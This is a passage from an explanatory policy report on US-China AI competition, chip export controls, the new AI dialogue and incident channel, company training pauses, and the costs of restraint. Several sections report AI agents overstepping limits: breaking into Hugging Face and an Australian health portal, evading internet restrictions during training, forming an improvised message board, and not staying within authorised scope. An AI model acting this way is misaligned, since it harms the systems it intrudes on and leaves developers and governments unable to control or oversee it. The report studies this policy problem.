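American officials have endorsed seeking a lead more clearly than using it to proceed cautiously. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that in advanced chips the country had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". A congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for artificial general intelligence in November 2024. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The government's AI Action Plan, published that July, was subtitled "Winning the Race". None of these statements specifies how far ahead America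 would need to be to slow down.

Hendrycks and his colleagues reject a bid for monopoly because rivals would try to stop it. A decisive lead is also doubtful if, as James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection, nuclear weapons would still protect their owners. He points out that nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, random movements and disconnected systems. RAND adds in a July 2026 paper that a country that lost the initial race might still pull ahead later if it coped better with accidents and disruption. In these cases, a lead could still bring enormous economic and military advantages, but not the power to dictate terms to everyone.

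### Chip export controls

The main way to keep the lead is to control chips. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China on 7 October 2022, with the stated aim of slowing China's military modernisation. A year later, it restricted more chips and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, partly because Chinese buyers were using intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences almost worldwide, with exemptions for allies. Nvidia complained that the rule risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

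The rule the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 extends the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s.

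At the speeds assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, and more than 50 years to match the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The 750-H100 threshold would therefore obstruct frontier training, but it is far too high to prevent all the training that a strict treaty would ban. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), officials add up the chips across digitally linked data centres. A company could presumably rent smaller amounts from several unconnected sites, which would be little use for one big training run but adequate for running finished models.

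The rule also applies to chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator that later starts renting too much computing power to a Chinese company needs a licence. Operators that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain one. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that files reports.

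How much this adds to the lead will depend on enforcement. Officials will judge applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule is not a ban. It may also be challenged in court. The Commerce Department used to say that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and had asked Congress for a law to change that, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also seems inconsistent with Washington's decision to permit sales of H200 chips to China.

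It also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Nobody had enforced that control, and it would not have stopped a thief. Still, a rival can get a country's technology faster by stealing model weights than by obtaining chips and training its own models, so guarding only the chips leaves the faster route open.

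### How much time a lead buys

Estimates of America's lead over China differ partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wildeford and Delaney, April 2025 | General capabilities, in the authors' judgement | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese and American models on a combined index of tests, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
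| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight and closed models on the same index, since January | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese and American AI as things stand | 6 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | The same, if China could not follow American companies so closely | 13 to 14 months |

The open-weight figures are only a proxy for China's position, and tests of published models don't cover what companies keep private. America's advantage in hardware would matter more once AI did most of the research, because whoever had more chips could run more AI researchers.

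A reasonable estimate of the present American lead over China is seven months. If both countries advance at the same speed and the leader stops, its rival catches up in seven months. If the leader continues at half speed, the rival needs 14 months to catch up, but the leader does seven months' work in that time, so it still gains only seven months for extra precautions. The total delay can't exceed the lead, however the leader spreads it, and using all of it leaves the leader no advantage for setting terms. Even if slowing American development also slowed China's and doubled the available time, 14 months would be short compared with the years of successful alignment research that MIRI's draft requires before anyone builds superintelligence.

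AI that speeds up research could turn a short lead into a large one. If the leader worked at five times its present pace for seven months, it would make almost three years of today's progress before its rival reached the point where the leader had started. But it would be racing through months it had meant to use for caution. The central difficulty with this strategy is that the more of that time the leader spends making its lead decisive, the less it has for making the project safer.

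The US government's own statements make it doubtful that it would choose safety. It would also have to restrain several companies at once. A company that slowed down to work on safety might lose its lead over an American competitor before it lost its lead over China, so a national lead does little for safety unless somebody coordinates the companies that hold it. A president who couldn't tell whether the lead was four months or 14 months would be tempted to assume the shorter one.

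China would respond in the meantime. It already has reasons to steal model weights and build its own chips, and tighter controls strengthen those reasons. The larger the lead looks, the more reason China has to take risks to close it, which is the "subversion" outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model. It might even resort to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney describe how America could refuse to give way by threatening massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and concealing its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. This strategy would also leave China unsure how close it was to defeat.

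### What threats and leads leave unsolved

MAIM needs a good deal of tacit agreement. Both powers have to recognise roughly the same line, keep their projects visible and vulnerable, and leave a rival alone if it stays behind that line. They could do this without a signed treaty, as the nuclear powers sometimes tolerated each other's spying, but each would have to trust that the other understood the arrangement. Threats can't replace containment either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a company well short of fully autonomous recursion, so MAIM would have permitted the work that produced them. Every permitted system would still need effective safeguards.

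A lead can postpone the need for agreement with China, provided that China neither catches up nor attacks. A lead also makes containment more urgent, because the leader is the first to build systems that nobody has controlled before, and it has to prevent their escape or theft for as long as the strategy lasts. If its researchers had not solved alignment when the seven months ran out, it would have to go ahead without knowing whether its system was aligned, or ask China to stop as well.

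## What restraint have governments and developers shown so far?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly asked the other to stop developing more capable AI. Since 2024 they have agreed to talk about AI, warn each other about accidents and keep people in charge of some military decisions, but none of this limits development. Export controls slow a rival's development but not the country's own. The only developers known to have held back their own work are AI companies that paused parts of it in 2026, mostly for a few weeks, and decided for themselves when to resume.

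| Meeting | What it dealt with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Communication | One round of talks between officials, with no joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Use of AI | Both presidents said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Communication | An agreement to open a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | Communication | A named dialogue and a planned channel for reporting incidents |
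| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Use of AI | Human involvement in military decisions, according to the American side |

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of the technology, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. They set no date for a second meeting.

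That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States had already adopted the same policy for itself in 2022, so the promise required no change from it. Neither side gained any means of checking the other's command systems. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

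In that month Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" that would above all keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Both governments want that, and neither has to slow its AI development to get it. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told AFP that the two sides might share their experience of managing AI's effects on society, such as youth employment. He thought that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. It probably would, but the two governments' dispute over how fast China can develop AI is about chips, so the dialogue would leave that dispute out.

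The dialogue took shape when Xi visited Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. The fact sheet also announced a separate channel for incidents. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including existing systems, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

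The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reported, and kept calling the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Analysts cited in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the forum might matter more in the long run than anything the leaders settled about trade at the summit.

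### When would one side warn the other?

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he wanted the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. China's public summary did not list testing among the topics.

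The U.S. and China have left most of their AI incident channel undefined. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the September announcement, found no starting date and no list of the information each side would share. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by mid-November the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what the recipient of an alert should do.

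The choice of threshold would make a large difference. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. July's break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government health portal would probably have met neither, because Australia isn't one of the two countries and OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

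A government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo said each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' improvised message board months before the public did, so without such a requirement the channel could go unused during the events it is meant for. Triolo thought the channel could still be useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. An alert detailed enough to help the recipient might reveal what a model can do or how it got out.

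If an AI agent escaped from an American test and started probing a Chinese electricity company, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. But a government that really was attacking could send the same warning as cover, so Beijing would want some evidence that the escape was an accident. The two governments would need to have agreed beforehand on what evidence would be enough. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria for alerts and for responding to them, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

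### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. According to China's official news agency Xinhua, as carried by the state newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The next day Bessent was more specific, telling the American television channel CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026).

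| | Chinese account, 19 November | Bessent, 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI in general | Military decisions |
| Content | AI should always remain under human control | Humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and no autonomy for AI in major military actions |
| Status | What Xi said the countries should do | What both presidents had agreed |
| Form | Written summary in state media | Television interview |

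The two accounts are compatible, since Xi may have agreed to more than his government published. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military commitment appeared in no written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech comparison of the two accounts, found no limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's report. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less but was firmer, because each government could hold the other to its published words.

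Bessent's wording also contains two standards, one requiring human involvement in "any" military decision and the other ruling out autonomy in "major" actions. Some air defence systems can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, which would break the first standard but perhaps not the second. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. An attack by 1,000 drones would need only one approval if the commander could approve the whole operation, but confirming 1,000 strikes at 30 seconds each would take one officer more than eight hours.

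The Chinese and American armed forces both have reasons to prefer the looser rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. He supported clear limits because commanders under wartime pressure might otherwise come to rely on whatever AI recommends. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anybody would monitor the understanding.

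Trump claimed more than Bessent did. Frudd quotes him as saying that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He gave no details and ruled out any regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". China has published nothing matching these guardrails.

### What each government says about limits

Trump wants safety measures that don't slow the United States down. In September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he said that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", but he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and he said America had to stay ahead. He also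 described the American lead as a safety measure, because he considered American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Chinese officials emphasized oversight more. Guo said in May that the two countries should work together on the development and governance of AI. In July another foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that China was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). During his visit to Washington, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to ensure AI was developed "for good" and stayed "under human control", according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*.

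China doesn't offer to limit its training runs or admit foreign inspectors in any of these statements. They are also easier for China to make because it is in second place and has less to lose from a general slowdown than the leader does, though that doesn't make them insincere. But China's ministries objected to the American rule of 16 November on renting chips abroad, which placed a limit on China. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington had to take concrete steps to undo the harm.

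### How much further could they go?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council staff member now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was the most pessimistic of the analysts VOA surveyed. He thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between America and China would allow. America leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep going. McGuire still valued the talks as a way for the two governments to understand the risks and build some confidence in each other.

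The other analysts also had modest hopes. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was a conversation about how each country saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Chan suggested limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust might prevent even those. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group recommended starting with agricultural trade, where progress is easier and might build trust.

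The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year, but it doesn't look promising for limits on AI. The American hosts have built the agenda around deregulation, energy and innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported a White House official as saying that Washington would press the other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. In early December, Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising Politico's reporting, said that nobody expected a separate session on technology and that the war in Ukraine would dominate.

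Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami and wants to do more. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact". It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). He hopes to conclude it at a summit in November 2027, though he told members of parliament that this would be too late to agree on safeguards. He warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to supervise and control it, according to Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa* (2026).

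Some British officials would start with standards that AI companies largely police themselves and introduce formal regulation later, when they expect resistance from Washington, Beijing or both. Even if all of Burnham's proposals were adopted, companies could keep developing more capable AI, though outsiders would know more about it. In the United States, the demand for a limit on development comes from outside the administration. After Alexandr Wang's essay on superintelligence in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027.

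### The developers' pauses

AI companies have gone further than governments in one respect, by occasionally stopping work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describe this pause and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run. Anthropic reported its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

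OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked it to an agent that had evaded restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government sites. A few days later, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

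| Company and month | What it held back | How long | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy | Two weeks | OpenAI resumed the work |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI started the run |
| Anthropic, by August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic's own decision |
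| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | No end date given | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | OpenAI's own decision |

Each decision could be enforced only by the company that made it, and that company could reverse it without asking anybody. The last decision also limits the use of AI more than its development, since a company can keep improving a model it hasn't released. The same is true of Anthropic's earlier decision to keep its Mythos model from the public so that hackers could not exploit it.

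The pauses are some evidence of restraint. OpenAI gave up working time while its competitors carried on, which a company that cared only about winning would be reluctant to do. But it also had commercial reasons to stop, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product and another break-in would have brought lawsuits and perhaps regulation. The August pause also lasted only two weeks, about a ninth of the four-month lead that the best closed models had over open-weight ones in May, and OpenAI suspended only part of its training. We therefore can't tell from it whether a company would stop for long enough to lose its lead.

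### Promises about the pace

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from some employees at the companies, argues for restraint that lasts longer than a repair. The signatories can refuse work or resign, which would matter if enough of the best researchers did so together, but they can't order their employer to stop a training run.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used his power cautiously. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of 12 September, he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

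Commentators soon began to discuss a slowdown, as in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). But both companies had promised to let outsiders observe them, not to slow down. An evaluator can discover that a company is speeding up, as METR did at Anthropic in the autumn, but has no authority to slow it down. Evaluators are also there by invitation, so the company can ask them to leave or redact their reports, as Anthropic did with METR's. Coordinating the pace of development would actually limit the companies, but several competitors would have to agree, and American competition law may prevent that without the government's help.

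The government chose a weaker, voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court, but Trump called it "morally binding" and promised to appoint somebody to oversee it. He could informally punish a company that ignores him through his control of government contracts and export licences. Even so, a company could comply fully with the accord and still build superintelligence as fast as it can.

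### First steps, or a better-managed race?

An optimist can point out that the governments have moved quickly since May. They had no regular talks, then agreed to a dialogue in one meeting and had plans for an alert system four months later. Washington and Moscow also began with communication during the Cold War. They set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August.

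Besides preventing misunderstandings, the incident channel could help governments agree on restraint. A government's report of its own accident is more convincing than a promise to hold back, because the report is embarrassing and may help a rival. If China and America each learned from the other's alerts that frontier systems kept escaping, both might raise their estimates of the danger, which would make agreement easier, as in the two-state game. But this would require governments to report accidents they could have kept quiet about.

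The same Cold War history supports a less hopeful view. The superpowers did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, nine years after the hotline, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile roughly tripled in the meantime. The hotline made an accidental war less likely, but it didn't slow the arms race. If superintelligence may be only a few years away, a nine-year delay between the first communication channel and the first limits would be far too long.

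The record so far fits this view better. Bessent has said that the military understanding does not affect the competition, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China asks for human control of AI but has not proposed any limit on its own laboratories. The companies' pauses followed particular failures, and their lasting promises concern evaluators and auditors. The hopeful interpretation is mainly a prediction about what governments will do next. It would be more credible if the governments published a threshold for reporting incidents, or if China put the Shenzhen commitment in writing. It would be much more credible if either government accepted a limit on its own training runs that the other could check.

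## Is restraint worth its cost?

A limit on AI development could work as planned and still do more harm than good. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) argues for preparing to slow down, then describes at length how slowing down could go wrong. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

### The case for brakes

Carlsmith thinks safe development depends on three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the danger in each step. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Restraint matters because safety progress takes time, even if AI speeds up alignment research. If researchers need two years to make the next generation of AI safe and it arrives in one, they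 will fail however good their work is.

Some people accept that humanity might face such a shortage of time but still reject restraint. Carlsmith says that if the shortage is real, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". That argument doesn't show that the shortage is real, so he puts most weight on "building the brakes", which means giving governments and companies the ability to slow down if the evidence calls for it. This ability has a drawback even if it is never used, because a government that can find and shut down every large data centre has gained power.

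Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about regulation within one country. A company would have to convince a neutral regulator that its next step was safe, as airlines and nuclear operators do, and its competitors would not see its secrets. This is much harder between rival powers, because some of an international regulator's staff might pass American methods to Beijing, which would help any secret project there. A plain halt avoids the problem, but Carlsmith thinks a workable scheme also needs a way to approve further development. He prefers standards that apply at each new level of capability over a single pause after which the race resumes.

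### What a year's delay costs

The most direct drawback of restraint is that people would wait longer for whatever good superintelligence could do. Bostrom (2026) gives the strongest version of this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, not to Russian roulette.

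In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 1,400 more years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 33%.

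Most supporters of restraint want to launch superintelligence later, not never, so the loss from a one-year delay matters more than the loss from never launching. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would prevent a share f of those deaths. A one-year delay would then lose 60 million × f lives, while each percentage point off the risk of extinction would save 80 million on average. The delay therefore saves more existing lives than it loses if it cuts the risk by more than 0.75 × f percentage points. That threshold is 0.75 points if superintelligence would prevent every death, and 0.075 points if it would prevent a tenth of them.

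The calculation leaves out future people, who would never exist if humanity died out. Counting them makes a much smaller reduction in risk worthwhile. The calculation also ignores how many years of life each death takes away. Many of those who die in a given year are old and might otherwise have had perhaps ten ordinary years left, while the average person alive has 40. Counting ordinary years lowers the reduction in risk needed from 0.75 points to about 0.19. But if superintelligence would give everyone another 1,400 years, the old lose about as much as the young by dying, and the reduction needed returns to roughly 0.75 points.

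Above all, the calculation leaves open whether delay reduces the risk. A year in which safety researchers learn nothing, or a reckless competitor catches up, could increase it. Carlsmith thinks the necessary reductions in risk would be quite easy to achieve for at least a few years. That seems plausible if the risk starts at 20%, since cutting it by a tenth lowers it by two percentage points in the first year. If it starts at 1%, even halving it lowers it by only half a point. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates of restraint who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast it is falling.

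Delay would have economic costs too. Bostrom worries that a pause could cause a recession and make people more inclined to fight over what they have. The best reply is that businesses could keep using existing models, and many have yet to find good uses for them. This reply is more convincing for a two-year pause than for a 20-year one.

### How long would it be worth waiting?

Bostrom's fuller model lets safety work reduce the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. The best delay, t, is

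t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of extinction from launching today, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If safety work cuts the risk by a proportion g each year, r is −ln(1 − g). When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results:

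| Yearly cut in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

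Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. The longest delays come in between.

Discounting the future usually lengthens the recommended wait, because centuries of extra life count for less relative to the next few decades. With an initial risk of 50% and 1% progress, a discount rate of 3% a year changes the recommendation from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the recommendation returns to launching at once. Because a modest change in preferences moves the recommendation this far, it is poor support for any particular date.

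The death rate matters at least as much. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's figure of 2.5% a year is too high and uses 0.75%, the share of people who die each year. A constant 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it overstates how many people will die in the next few years, because death rates are low for most of life and climb steeply towards the end.

While humanity waits, it also faces other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed such background risks against the risk of launching AGI, and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a launch risk of a few per cent.

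The next table applies all three rates to an initial risk of 20%, the top of the 10–20% range that Common Dreams attributes to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The values in the last column maximise humanity's chance of survival, assuming that a safe superintelligence would end the other dangers.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Existing people, at Bostrom's 2.5% | Existing people, at 0.75% | Humanity's survival, at 0.1% |
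|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 7 years |

Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people alive today would age and their death rate would rise. Even so, Bostrom's preference for short delays depends heavily on the death rate he assumes and on counting only existing people. He mentions his own 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays could be best for humanity if they lowered existential risk.

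The best launch date also depends on a person's age. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the formula gives an immediate launch as best for someone with a 5% chance of dying each year, which is typical at around 80 in rich countries. For someone with a 1% chance, typical at around 60, the best wait is more than eight years, though accounting for ageing would shorten it. Bostrom argues that the sick and the poor also have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a policy that prioritizes the worst off would move faster. Old people might still prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom notes that young people care about their grandparents too.

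He expects safety work to be most productive in the months just before full deployment, when developers can study a system that is already capable of general work. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it. But this assumes that they can stop at the right moment and keep the system confined while they study it. Competition makes the stop doubtful, and confinement is doubtful too, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

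In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied in the paper's online discussion that he would not necessarily endorse, all things considered, a view that counts only existing people, though he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. On that reading, the paper shows that delay has a serious drawback, but not that the drawback is decisive.

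### Handing the lead to somebody worse

If a pause binds only careful developers, careless ones may continue the work. Bostrom warns that projects could go underground or move to less cooperative states, and that a national security exemption could shift them into the military. Carlsmith worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian governments, which might then gain permanent dominance. He thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

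Suppose a careful developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 30% chance. A pause would cut the careful developer's risk to 5%, but it might let the rival finish first. If the chance of that is q, the total risk is 5% × (1 − q) + 30% × q, so the pause reduces the danger only if q is below 20%. A company can keep q low by pausing for less time than its lead, but a country can't if it stops for ten years while its rivals continue.

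Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence threatens every country wherever it is built, so a national ban has to come with an international effort to prevent and deter its development elsewhere. This argument is good if nobody could control the system. If an authoritarian state might control it, that state could still see an advantage in cheating, and its rivals would have something to fear besides extinction.

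### When the pause ends

Chips and ideas can accumulate during a pause, an effect known as an overhang. If the number of chips doubled and training efficiency tripled each year, a training run could use 216 times as much effective compute after three years (2³ × 3³). If every limit were then lifted on the same day, developers could use all of that growth at once, and people would have had no experience of the systems in between.

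Christiano once used a similar argument to defend the chatbot training method he helped invent. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes him as saying that holding the method back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, slowing progress now but making it faster later. Conjecture replies that early progress compounds, so even a small acceleration brings forward the day somebody deploys a lethal system. It adds that if every safety researcher reasoned as Christiano did, their small accelerations would add up.

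The overhang is a better argument against ending a pause suddenly than against pausing. In the example, developers would have gone through the same 216-fold increase without a pause, and regulators could spread it over another three years by raising the limit sixfold each year. Researchers would also have had three extra years to work on safety. But regulators can raise a limit gradually only while the agreement holds. If it collapses, everybody can use the accumulated chips and ideas at once, and the jump is larger the longer the pause has lasted. A hardwired pause, with no new training chips, would leave only the part of the jump that comes from better algorithms.

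### The power to enforce

Carlsmith worries most that restraint would concentrate power. Regulation doesn't have to do this, since America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. But no neutral body can play that role between countries, so states might merge their AI projects or let one country impose the rules by force. Monitoring large data centres is already fairly intrusive. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary". Bostrom thinks such an enforcement system might eventually become a global totalitarian one.

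The best reply is that winning a race also concentrates power, and more time could help societies prepare checks on it. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing what they do and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date makes permanent control less likely, but each renewal gives a rival a convenient moment to leave the agreement. The trade-off is easiest to accept for a short slowdown, when governments can concentrate on large data centres. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute, but he is much less confident about decades.

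### The case for prohibition

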